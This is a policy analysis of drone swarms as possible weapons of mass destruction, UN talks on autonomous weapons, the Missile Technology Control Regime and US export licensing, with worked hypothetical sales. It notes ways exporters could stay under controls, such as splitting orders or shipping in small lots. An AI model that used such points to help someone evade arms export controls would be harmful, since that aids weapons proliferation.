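The evidence on autonomy in combat supports only part of his case. Most small drones at the front in Ukraine still have human pilots, as he says, and AI takes over only for the final approach. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate groups of about three to eight drones, but a person still authorised the strike. Activists say armed forces have used drones that strike independently in some instances, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer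 robots* (2026). Such reports are hard to check because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

Production is a smaller obstacle. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024 by its government's count, most of them small and flown by hand. That output does not show that anyone can coordinate 10,000 drones, but the attack Choussat fears would need little coordination. Many of its drones could search independently, without a human controller or much communication. They would not fit neatly into either of Kallenborn's two definitions.

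Choussat's most convincing argument is about jamming. Radio jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation, so it does little against a drone that steers by its own cameras and computer. A true swarm is still vulnerable because its drones must communicate to coordinate closely. If they keep radio silence to avoid jamming, they are less effective as a group.

Defences against drones have a mixed record. On one night in September 2025 Russia launched 810 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine, whose air force said it stopped 747 of them, or 92%. The raid killed fewer than ten people. It is an imperfect test because it was not designed to kill as many civilians as possible, but it shows that a prepared country can face hundreds of drones without mass casualties. But if the same defence stopped the same share of 10,000 drones, nearly 800 would get through, and the share stopped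 might fall as defenders ran short of ammunition.

Choussat replies that defences must be in place beforehand and cannot cover a whole city. This argument is persuasive for cities far from any war, most of which have little protection. He also argues that shooting down drones costs more than making them. This is less true than it used to be for larger drones, because Ukraine now uses interceptors costing a few thousand dollars against attack drones that cost many times more.

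Choussat and Kallenborn also disagree about deterrence. Choussat thinks swarms would appeal to weaker states because they are easier to control than biological weapons and more destructive than chemical ones. Kallenborn compares them mainly with nuclear weapons. A swarm could frighten a poorly defended neighbour without being a substitute for a nuclear arsenal.

As of late 2026, the components exist, but there is no public evidence of a complete weapon that works on the scale Choussat describes. A company could develop most of the components under lawful contracts for battlefield drones, and engineers who take their skills abroad from Ukraine could speed up development in other countries. The customer would decide whether to use the finished weapon against civilians.

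### Objections to the label

Drone swarms kill with ordinary explosives, so classing them as weapons of mass destruction would make an already broad term less useful. US criminal law already counts an ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, and prosecutors used that law against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. Kallenborn reports that some scholars would drop the term altogether, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ so much in the damage they do and the defences they require.

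He proposes to limit the category with a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. A swarm with one armed drone would not qualify. But governments would have to agree on a cut-off, and a buyer could stay below it by splitting an order.

Kallenborn also cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of respondents supported American military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if the Syrian government were to use chemical weapons on its people. He concludes that the label "weapon of mass destruction" does not mislead the public, since people reacted just as strongly to the term "chemical weapons". But the poll may also count against his proposal, because if people respond to the particular weapon, applying the broader label to a swarm might change few minds.

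Another objection is that conventional bombing can also be scaled up to kill many people. In March 1945 American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, mostly with incendiaries, yet governments do not class incendiary bombs as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn draws on the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who argued that bombing need not be indiscriminate, whereas weapons of mass destruction seem inherently so. This answers only part of the objection, because a commander can also send an autonomous swarm where there are no civilians. A better reply is that the Tokyo raid took hundreds of bombers and trained crews, while drones might give comparable power to a state with no real air force. That is a good reason to limit the spread of swarms, whether or not governments class them as weapons of mass destruction.

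Arms control treaties would also be difficult to apply. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium, but a swarm would be illegal because of its software, which its owner can copy, hide or replace after an inspection. Kallenborn suggests examining wreckage and counting armed drones, since a very large swarm almost certainly needs autonomy. But a simple count would also cover large fleets of drones that people fly individually.

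### What would follow in law

If governments accepted Kallenborn's argument, the clearest effects would be in space and on the seabed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 ban placing nuclear weapons and other "weapons of mass destruction" there, but neither defines the term. Few companies plan to put swarms in either place. Rivals of the United States might use the new classification to object to the missile interceptors it wants in orbit, although weapons aimed at missiles would hardly meet the test of mass casualties.

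The other main treaties would not change, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the chemical and biological conventions each cover particular weapons. Resolution 1540 does too. Kallenborn suggests extending the resolution to ready-made autonomous swarms and to software that lets drones collaborate and choose targets. The Security Council would have to agree, and any permanent member could veto the change. Even if the resolution were extended, a company working lawfully for its own government would not count as a non-state actor under it.

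Kallenborn wants export controls to cover these swarms too. Current licensing thresholds apply to each drone separately, so a new rule would have to account for the number of drones and their software. Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not by itself make military intervention lawful, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

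### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments are discussing a more direct route under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of "one or more weapons" and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That wording is broad enough to cover a swarm as a single system.

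The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report requires human judgement and control, but Russia, the United States and others weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). They had references to predictability and reliability removed, along with references to design and development, the stages at which a company does most of its work. The text still contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

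The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

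Most governments want to go further. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and in October 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to back a call for negotiations. Supporters could draft a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but it would bind only the states that joined. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed a stronger agreement.

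A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover most of the swarms Kallenborn has in mind without classifying them as weapons of mass destruction, but it would not cover thousands of drones that people send to preset coordinates, even coordinates in a city.

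## The Missile Technology Control Regime: text, reinterpretation and coverage

The main missile suppliers have had a common rule for large missiles and drones since 1987, while diplomats have yet to agree on one for autonomous weapons. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* fill about two pages and leave every decision to the exporting government except those on the sale of missile factories.

### What the guidelines require

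The strong presumption of denial covers Category I items "regardless of their purpose", so it still applies if a company shows that its missile carries conventional explosives or that its rocket will launch satellites. The guidelines allow for national space programmes only if they could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, which is hard to show for a rocket that shares most of its technology with a ballistic missile.

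On the "rare occasions" when a government approves a Category I sale, the buyer must give assurances about how it will use the item. The buyer must also agree to get the seller's consent before modifying, copying or passing on the item or anything derived from it. A country that bought a missile and developed a better one from it would need the original seller's consent to export the new version.

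A system that contains a Category I item, such as a large rocket stage, counts as Category I as a whole, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. If a start-up builds its system around a stage bought from another company, the export restriction on the stage therefore applies to the whole system, subject to the same exception.

The ban on exporting Category I production facilities applies "until further notice". A country that buys a factory instead of finished missiles can become a supplier itself. The ban is a problem for commercial firms because governments that buy weapons often want some of the work done in their own country. It does not cover designs and production know-how, but governments should examine these as strictly as the equipment itself, as far as national law allows.

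For everything on the list, including Category II items, officials weigh six factors: whether the sale raises concerns about weapons of mass destruction, what missile and space programmes the buyer has and wants, how much the item would add to a delivery system, what the buyer promises to do with it, which treaties apply, and whether terrorists might get hold of it. None of the six concerns quantity, so officials have no instruction to treat an order for 5,000 long-range drones differently from an order for five.

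The final decision on an export remains the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". The regime has no court or penalties, so partners rely on exchanging information and pressing one another in private. In CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), Tom Karako describes a "no undercut" policy, under which all partners refuse an export that any one of them has refused. The regime's own account is weaker and mentions only consulting before such an export.

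Formal changes to the regime need the consent of all 35 partners, but any government can read the existing text more loosely without asking the others. The United States has therefore changed its practice by reinterpreting the text.

### Members, adherents and China

| Status | States |
|---|---|
| Partners (35) | Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, United States. Asia-Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea. Africa: South Africa. European Union: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden. Other European states and Turkey: Iceland, Norway, Russia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
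| Formal adherents (4) | Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia |
| Announced that they would follow the guidelines, without the formal procedure (6) | China, Iraq, Israel, North Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia |
| Other missile makers outside the regime | Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Taiwan |

Ukraine joined the regime in 1998, so Fire Point's government has accepted the guidelines, as has Castelion's. India, which joined in 2016, is the only new member since 2004, according to *The Expansion of the NewSpace Industry and Missile Technology Proliferation Risks* (Brockmann and Héau, 2024). Disagreements among members have since made it unlikely that others will join. Non-member adherents promise to follow the guidelines and can receive briefings, but they have no vote.

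China, where the YKJ-1000's maker is based, promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines. The partners have never agreed to admit it, partly because of its past missile exports, and it openly criticises the export control regimes. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China exports Category I drones. China nevertheless introduced its own new controls on missile and drone technology in 2024.

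Membership of the regime is a poor guide to how a state behaves. Russia is a partner, yet it has bought missiles from North Korea and drones from Iran. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, regard Russia as a member in little more than name and suggest that the other partners find a way to make decisions without it.

### How Washington loosened its reading

The United States had long been stricter than the guidelines required, according to *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* by Van Diepen, who once ran the State Department's non-proliferation bureau. From 1993 Washington refused all Category I exports to countries outside the regime. It also declined to help partners with their own large missiles unless it had supported the programme before 1987, which in practice meant only the British and French nuclear forces. Wilson and Swope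 argue that Washington had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial.

The first reinterpretation concerned drones. From 2017 the Trump administration asked the other partners to move slower drones into Category II. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* records that two years of talks produced no agreement. On 24 July 2020 the president decided, without the other partners, that the United States would treat a selected group of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. Christopher Ford, the State Department official behind the change, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the regime was "gravely out of date" for many drones.

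The speed rule let General Atomics offer its Reaper, and Northrop Grumman its Global Hawk, without having to overcome the presumption of denial. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names both drones. A start-up with a large airship or cargo drone would have benefited in the same way. The presumption still applied to cruise missiles of any speed. The American proposal to the partners had included a definition of a cruise missile, which matters because a slow one-way attack drone able to carry 500 kg could plausibly be classed either as a cruise missile or as a drone covered by the speed rule.

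President Biden kept the speed rule. On 3 January 2025, he signed a memorandum that covered more than drones. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) promises "increased flexibility" in reviewing exports of Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to "certain partners with strong export control systems". It also allows case-by-case review of launcher technology for vetted foreign space programmes, including commercial ones. The general policy against helping non-members acquire large military missiles remains in place.

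An American missile company may now be able to sell a Category I weapon to a close ally, or parts for the ally's own missile. A rocket company could offer an engine or a stage to a foreign launch firm that the US government would previously have refused, even in some countries outside the regime. But the government has not published a list of eligible countries. Wilson and Swope infer that Australia and Britain qualify, and that India may too, since the national security adviser announced the policy there. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) predicts that the vagueness will make licensing officers cautious and discourage companies from applying.

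The Australian centre also credits the reforms with helping to secure American approval for Tomahawk cruise missile sales to Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. This is doubtful for Japan and Australia, because Washington approved their sales in 2023, before the memorandum, when the rules had been eased only for drones and satellites. A determined administration could already overcome the presumption of denial for a close ally. The memorandum may matter more to smaller companies, which cannot count on a president to push their sales through.

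Experts disagree about whether the memorandum narrowed the ban on exporting factories. The memorandum rules out exporting "complete production facilities" with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. Van Diepen reads this as confirming the absolute ban. The United States Studies Centre reads it as a narrower ban, and the wording favours that view, since the guidelines contain neither "complete" nor "independently". On the narrower reading, an American firm could set up an assembly line abroad that still depended on rocket motors from the United States. However, the White House also promised to act consistently with the guidelines, and only a licence would settle the question.

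The memorandum names AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, as one of its purposes. In 2024 the United States had stopped requiring individual licences for much of its arms trade with the two allies, but it left nearly all MTCR technology on a list of exclusions. Wilson and Swope wrote in March 2025 that the government still had to shorten the list to match the new policy. The policy therefore improved missile makers' chances of getting a licence, but they still had to apply for one.

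In September 2025 the second Trump administration dropped the speed test for drones. The State Department said on 15 September that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR has never covered. Officials now judge each sale under the general policy on conventional arms transfers. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025) names General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril among the companies that stood to gain, and reports that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

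A Reaper flies well below 800 km/h, so the 2020 rule should already have removed that obstacle. Karako writes in his CSIS paper that the State Department's non-proliferation offices wrote the instructions for applying the rule, and that the new process brought its own delays and conditions. If he is right, a company's prospects depend as much on who handles its application as on the published policy. The 2025 change newly helped makers of fast, jet-powered combat drones, which the 2020 rule had not covered.

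This makes little difference to the smaller missiles that many new firms make. The payloads of Anduril's Barracuda-500 and probably Castelion's Blackbeard are too small for Category I, so neither missile would have faced the presumption of denial on payload and range alone. Both still need an ordinary arms export licence.

The Commerce Department eased its own drone export rules on 13 August 2026, as Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* describes. Days later, a new White House defence-industrial strategy left open a further loosening of missile technology controls for the closest allies, according to *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency RIA Novosti. The strategy also calls for keeping advanced military technology from potential adversaries, and it does not permit companies to sell anything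 new.

### Whether to loosen the rules further

Karako's case for deeper reform begins with the origin of the thresholds. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group tried to define a nuclear-capable missile. A staff member at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, so the group set the payload threshold at 500 kg. It based the range threshold of 300 km on the Korean peninsula, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. The group also proposed an accuracy of about 10 km, which is good enough to hit a city with a nuclear weapon but nearly useless for any other purpose.

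Large missiles are no longer tied to nuclear weapons, because modern guidance can land them within metres of a target. That accuracy makes them worth buying with conventional warheads, and many governments want them. Karako argues that refusing to sell has only led other countries to make their own, and that China sells drones without the conditions on use that the United States imposes. Wilson and Swope add that American refusals led South Korea to turn to Russian suppliers for its space programme.

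Some of Karako's examples are weaker than others. He blames the MTCR for the fact that Ukraine had Turkish Bayraktar drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine did order its first Bayraktars before the speed rule, but a Bayraktar is also far cheaper than a Reaper. Kuramitsu (2025) notes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that Washington went on withholding large drones from Kyiv after 2020 for fear that Russia would capture the technology. Karako also finds it peculiar that officials once held up sales of Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor because its booster might serve as an attack missile. Fire Point's FP-7 attack missile follows the design of a Soviet interceptor, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

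Karako would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, and let American firms help them build missile factories. He would keep the control list and the no-undercut policy for everyone else. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, other designated allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. Karako also expects conventional missiles to make allies less tempted to acquire nuclear ones. Shortly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Japan's former prime minister Abe Shinzo suggested that his country consider sharing American nuclear weapons, and polls in South Korea have shown support for similar ideas.

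Van Diepen objects that other suppliers can use the same freedom. If the United States can decide for itself which friends deserve an exception, so can Russia, which could sell Iran missile technology by calling it support for a space programme. He thinks the January 2025 policy made this easier. Western governments had opposed Iranian and North Korean space launchers, arguing that launchers and ballistic missiles are interchangeable. That argument is harder to make while the United States helps some non-members with launchers but refuses them missiles.

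Reformers reply that Russia, Iran and North Korea already trade missiles and drones, whatever Washington does. This argument is persuasive for those three governments but is weaker for Turkey, South Korea and India, which have growing missile industries, a commercial interest in exports and good relations with the United States. These three are more likely to follow an American example, and their companies could supply buyers that Russia does not reach.

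The first loosening led to another. According to the Congressional Research Service, Van Diepen warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later be used to justify one for conventionally armed missiles. In 2025 the Biden memorandum covered missiles, and Karako now cites the treatment of drones as a reason to go further.

Even allies can pass technology on. Karako himself mentions the Ching Feng, a ballistic missile that Taiwan tested in 1978 and that allegedly drew on American Lance technology obtained through Israel. Reformers answer that ordinary arms sales carry their own safeguards. In the CSIS discussion of September 2025, Karako pointed out that buyers of fighter aircraft must accept conditions on human rights, security and technology protection, and that these would apply to drones too. Such conditions are easier to enforce on an aircraft, because the buyer needs American spare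 parts for thirty years, than on a missile that is stored and fired once.

Both sides also claim that the other's policy creates foreign competitors. Karako thinks refusals drive allies to develop their own weapons, while Van Diepen thinks American help will create future rivals. Either could be true for a given country. The United States Studies Centre recommends that Washington collect figures on licence approvals, market share and diversion to hostile governments, which would help settle the dispute.

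The MTCR does not limit what a country builds at home. The longest test of such a limit was in South Korea, which agreed with Washington to cap its missiles' range at 180 km from 1979, 300 km from 1997 and 800 km from 2012, with a 500 kg payload each time. The limits shaped South Korea's arsenal for four decades, although Karako takes the two governments' decision to scrap them in 2021 as proof that demand for missiles eventually overrides such restrictions. They had this effect because Seoul depended on an ally that cared about them, and few governments have that kind of influence over Ukraine or India.

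The ban on exporting factories is the rule most worth keeping in any reform. It is the only rule in the guidelines that a government cannot satisfy by calling an export a "rare occasion", so partners can tell when it has been breached.

### Space companies outside the regime

The regime's reach also depends on where the companies are. Brockmann and Héau led a SIPRI survey of 84 countries: the 35 partners, the 4 formal adherents and 45 others chosen because they export missiles, handle goods in transit or have a young space industry. The researchers searched company websites, trade journals, investment databases and business registers. They identified more than 600 space firms founded since 2004 that develop, test, produce or market the kinds of technology on the MTCR's control list.

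That figure is a rough minimum. In partner countries, the researchers looked only for at least one firm in each of the list's 17 categories. In the other 49 countries, they tried to find every relevant firm, but reported ranges because start-ups open and close often. They included companies whose products fell below the technical thresholds, reasoning that these firms probably have the know-how to exceed them. They did not test whether any given product needs a licence, and they stress that being counted does not make a company a proliferation risk.

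Of the 49 countries outside the regime, 27 had such companies. China had 76 to 100, Israel had 11 to 15, six other countries had 6 to 10 each, and the remaining 19 had no more than five each. China therefore had between about a third and three-fifths of the firms outside the regime. Brockmann and Héau attribute its lead partly to a decision to place rocket projects in the commercial sector, where many firms receive technology from state-owned missile makers.

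Sixteen of the 27 countries had put a current or earlier version of the MTCR list into their export laws. In the other eleven, which had not adopted any version, a rocket company might need no licence to sell a part that would require one in France or Japan.

The gap in coverage is probably small for now. Of the eight countries with more than five firms, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia must apply the EU's control list, which incorporates the MTCR's, and Malaysia and Singapore also apply the MTCR list. So at least eight of the eleven countries without the list have five relevant firms or fewer. But a broker looking for missile parts needs only one willing supplier, and a company could move to a country without the list to avoid controls at home.

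Companies may not follow the list even where it is law. Brockmann and Héau found that many young space firms have no compliance department and know little about controls on software and know-how. Staff change jobs often, and engineers may share controlled data with a foreign supplier or client without realising that this counts as an export. Brockmann and Héau recommend that governments visit the companies, which is practical where there are fewer than ten. As of 2024, only the United States had published export control guidance specifically for commercial space firms.

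The survey was designed for the space industry, so it says little about companies that set out to make weapons. Fire Point was only two years old when the survey appeared, and a drone maker would not normally have counted as a space company. Nobody has published a comparable survey of private missile makers.

### Small launchers as a route to missiles

Brockmann and Héau worry most about companies that make small launchers, which are rockets that can put up to 2,000 kg into orbit. In October 2024 they counted 118 active projects in 28 countries, and 21 of the projects had a rocket in operation. Ninety-four projects were in partner states. The other 24 were in China, which had 16, and in Iran, Israel, Malaysia, the Philippines, Romania, Singapore and Taiwan. All eight already had at least short-range missiles.

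Customers increasingly want to replace damaged satellites at short notice, so some companies are developing solid-fuel rockets that they can build in series and store until needed. Others have explored launching from a truck. Armies want the same features in ballistic missiles. Many launcher firms are also short of money, which could make them easier targets for foreign missile programmes.

In the French study *The Rise of Small Launchers*, Maire (2024) agrees with Brockmann and Schiller that there is no known case of a launcher being turned into a missile, even in North Korea or Iran. He also notes that earlier fears about proliferation did not come true. He counted around 178 small launcher programmes by 2023, more than SIPRI did, but thought most had an uncertain future.

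Maire leaves open the possibility of conversion. Suborbital flights show that a launcher can follow a ballistic path, and engineers could plan a common core for both vehicles from the start. The historical record also comes mostly from large launchers that are slow to prepare, and the truck-launched and storable designs are too new to have much of a record.

The two studies also look at different dangers. Maire asks whether a whole launcher is converted into a missile, while Brockmann and Héau are more concerned with parts, software and people moving from a launcher company to a missile programme. A state could get a valuable motor design from a bankrupt start-up without converting a rocket. Neither study measured how often such transfers happen.

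One practical option is to regulate launchers by how closely they resemble missiles. Wilson and Swope suggest separating liquid-fuelled launchers from solid-fuelled ones. A government could then relax licensing to an ally for rockets that burn very cold propellants, which armies tend to avoid, but keep strict review for solid-fuel rockets designed for storage and quick launch. The MTCR list currently puts both in Category I if they are large enough.

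### A hypothetical sale

Suppose a Ukrainian company has a working ballistic missile with the 800 kg payload and 850 km range claimed for the FP-9. Poland asks for 50 missiles and an assembly line to build more.

The missile exceeds both Category I thresholds, so the presumption of denial applies. It applies even though Poland wants conventional warheads, and even though Ukrainian paperwork might describe the missile as an unmanned aerial vehicle, because large drones also fall into Category I. The company cannot give the required assurances itself. The Ukrainian government would have to decide that this is one of the rare occasions when a Category I export is allowed, obtain binding promises from the Polish government on use, copying and resale, and accept responsibility for ensuring that Poland keeps them.

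Poland does well on the six factors. It belongs to the MTCR, has no weapons of mass destruction and has joined the treaties that ban or restrict them. Ukraine could argue to the other partners that selling Poland the 50 missiles is a genuine exception. The same factors would weigh more heavily against a sale to Saudi Arabia, which is outside the regime and already owns ballistic missiles, but Ukraine would still make the decision.

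Exporting the assembly line is harder to justify. If it counts as a Category I production facility, the guidelines prohibit Ukraine from exporting it, even to Poland. Ukraine could use the American memorandum's wording to argue that a line dependent on Ukrainian rocket motors is not a complete facility. The United States would find it awkward to object, because its own interpretation is similar.

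The company could instead offer a weaker version for export. Limiting the range in software would not work, because the MTCR counts the greatest range the design allows. A lighter warhead would not work either, because the rocket could still carry a heavier one. To get the range below 300 km, the engineers would have to cut the missile's speed at burnout by at least 40%, since range grows roughly with the square of speed. That would require a much smaller motor, and the resulting missile would not be the weapon Poland asked for.

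If Ukraine approved the original sale over its partners' objections, the regime could not punish it. Partners could complain or refuse to supply parts for later missiles. A government whose companies made components already in the missile might have more leverage, because its law may require Ukraine to seek permission before re-exporting them.

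## National licensing of drones and missiles

The MTCR leaves each decision to the exporting government, so a company needs approval from its own country's licensing office to export a weapon. American rules affect the most firms, including foreign ones that use American parts, and the US government changed many of these rules in 2026.

Suppose an American start-up builds a jet-powered strike drone that carries 45 kg of explosive for 900 km and finds its target with its own camera and software. These figures are close to what Anduril advertises for the Barracuda-500. The start-up wants to sell 300 of the drones to Australia at $200,000 each, and later make them there with an Australian partner.

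### Which list the drone is on

The company itself classifies the drone, and can ask the State Department for a ruling if it is unsure. An armed drone designed for strikes belongs on the US Munitions List, so ITAR applies and the State Department decides on the licence. A "loitering munition", a drone that waits or searches for a target and then destroys itself on it, flies like an aircraft but strikes like a missile, so it is less obvious whether it belongs in the list's aircraft or missile category. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, a 2024 proposal to rewrite the missile category, included a definition of the term.

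A drone without a warhead may be licensed differently. The Commerce Department controls less sensitive military drones under the EAR's entry for military aircraft, and civil drones under another entry. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, if a maker adds any feature for a military customer that a civil version would not have, however minor, it should check the drone against the military entry. A start-up that sells the same airframe to parcel companies and armies may therefore have to classify two versions of it.

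Autonomy matters less to the classification than weapons and range do. However, the Munitions List does name flight-control systems that let drones swarm.

### Review, conditions and notice to Congress

Every American maker of weapons on the Munitions List must register with the State Department, even if it never exports. The start-up then applies for a licence to sell to Australia and attaches a certificate in which the buyer promises not to pass the drones on without American consent. Licensing officers normally consult the Pentagon, which considers whether the sale would expose technology that American forces rely on. Because the drone can fly more than 300 km, officials from several agencies also review the sale under the missile technology rules. Its payload is far below 500 kg, so they do not apply a presumption of denial.

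The State Department decided about 25,000 ITAR licence applications worth roughly $200 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The average was about $8 million. Officials can approve a sale with conditions, such as requiring the company to withhold the targeting software's source code or limiting what its engineers may explain during training.

The State Department must notify Congress before it licenses a large sale. In early 2025 the threshold for Australia and other close allies was $25 million for "major defense equipment", a legal class that depends on what a weapon cost to develop and produce, and $100 million for other arms. The start-up's $60 million order would therefore go to Congress only if the drone counted as major defense equipment. Congress would then have 15 days to act, compared with 30 for most other buyers. It could block the sale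 only by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The department must publish these notifications in the Federal Register. In April 2025 an executive order directed officials to ask Congress to raise the thresholds.

Dollar thresholds work better for expensive weapons than for cheap ones. For less than $25 million, a buyer could order 124 of the start-up's drones, or more than 450 of Fire Point's FP-1s at $55,000 each. Congress might therefore receive notice of a sale of a few dozen advanced missiles but not of a drone fleet large enough to overwhelm an air defence.

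### Making the drone in Australia

The start-up needs a manufacturing licence agreement to make the drone in Australia. The agreement sets out what know-how the partner receives and where it may sell, and the State Department must approve it. If the weapon counts as significant combat equipment, Congress is also notified, whatever the agreement's value. Drones made from American designs stay under American re-export rules, so Australia would need US permission to sell one to Indonesia. These rules give the US government much less control over what the Australian engineers learn by making the drones than over the drones themselves.

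In June 2025 Anduril and the German arms maker Rheinmetall announced a partnership to design and manufacture the Barracuda and solid rocket motors for European forces. *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026) lists it among many transatlantic links.

Australia has an advantage over Germany here because its approved companies can use the AUKUS licence exemption, which took effect in September 2024. The State Department's rule *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), published on 30 December 2025, sets out the final terms. By then, more than 700 Australian and British entities had joined.

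The exemption probably would not cover the start-up's drone, because it excludes most missile items and larger drones. The State Department estimated that these exclusions apply to about 18% of licence requests for the two countries. It decided those requests in an average of 16.6 days, so a sale to Australia can be quick even when it needs a licence.

Companies had asked the department to shorten the list. One proposal would have limited the missile entry to complete drones, and another would have removed a class of mid-sized rocket motors. The department refused both because it did not want exporters deciding for themselves what phrases such as "for use in rocket systems" mean. An official can correct a misreading on a licence application before anything is shipped, but under an exemption the goods may already have left before an official sees the mistake.

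The department had, however, removed swarm flight-control systems from the missile entry. Unless another entry covers them, the start-up could send its Australian partner a swarm's coordination system without a licence, but would still need one to send a single long-range airframe. This is a strange result if small drones could become strategic through large numbers and coordination.

Approved companies still need American consent to send goods on to a fourth country, although the December rule added an exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces. The law also still requires notice to Congress when a transfer reaches a threshold value. But the department tells companies using the exemption to calculate the value of each shipment, so a large order shipped in small lots might never reach the threshold.

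### The American changes of 2026

The Commerce Department began with civil drones. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* allowed companies to export drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also widened licence exceptions, which let exporters that meet set conditions ship without applying for an individual licence. The exceptions now cover some drones with a range of at least 300 km and some with aerosol dispensers, as Arnold & Porter's *BIS Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) explains.

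A second Commerce rule took effect on 13 August. It raised the flight endurance at which national security controls apply to drones from 30 minutes to 3 hours and dropped a test of how well the drone copes with wind, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The old rule covered drones with an endurance between 30 minutes and an hour only if they could fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h, according to the law firm WSGR.

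Exporters can now send civil drones with a flight time below 3 hours and a range below 300 km to most countries without a licence, except to military users in certain countries, such as China. Stricter controls remain on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, because an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the expensive equipment.

Commerce kept its missile technology controls on any drone that can fly 300 km, whatever it carries. A drone flying faster than 100 km/h covers that distance before it reaches the longer endurance limit of three hours. A propeller-driven attack drone that cruises at 180 km/h, for example, covers 300 km in an hour and forty minutes. The longer limit therefore does not release deep-strike drones from these controls.

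The licence exceptions matter more for range. One of them lets exporters send a drone that flies 300 km or more to a group of close partners without an individual licence, as long as it cannot carry 500 kg that far. If the drone is a military model under Commerce control, the exporter first needs approval for that specific model. Neither rule applies to the start-up's armed drone, because it is on the Munitions List.

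The August rule had an economic motive as well as a security one. On the same day, the president imposed tariffs on certain imported drones and parts, and Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes both measures as support for the American drone industry.

The State Department's main proposal followed on 1 October. According to Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026), it would take most radar altimeters, some grenade launchers, some protective eyewear and many submarine parts off the Munitions List. It would also remove simple parts such as brackets, hinges and tyres from the list's catch-all entries. It would not shorten the missile category. Of the items removed, the altimeters are the most relevant to strike drones, since a low-flying weapon has to measure its height above the ground.

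Items that leave the Munitions List would move to Commerce control, according to the National Law Review, so exporters might still need a licence for them. The proposal would also clarify when a modified weapon stops counting as a weapon. In the department's example, summarised on Mondaq, a helicopter designed to deliver munitions stays on the list even if its owner removes the weapons and uses it only to fight fires, because the airframe was built for the munitions. By the same reasoning, removing the warhead from a strike drone would not make the drone a civil aircraft.

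One part of the proposal would tighten the rules on rockets. American rules do not treat a launch into space as an export. The proposal would limit this exclusion to items that go into or beyond orbit, so a suborbital rocket, which follows much the same path as a ballistic missile, would not qualify.

The October proposal was still open for comment on 30 November, according to Benesch's *ITAR Proposed Changes* (2026). The National Law Review's working estimate for a final rule is late 2027 to 2028.

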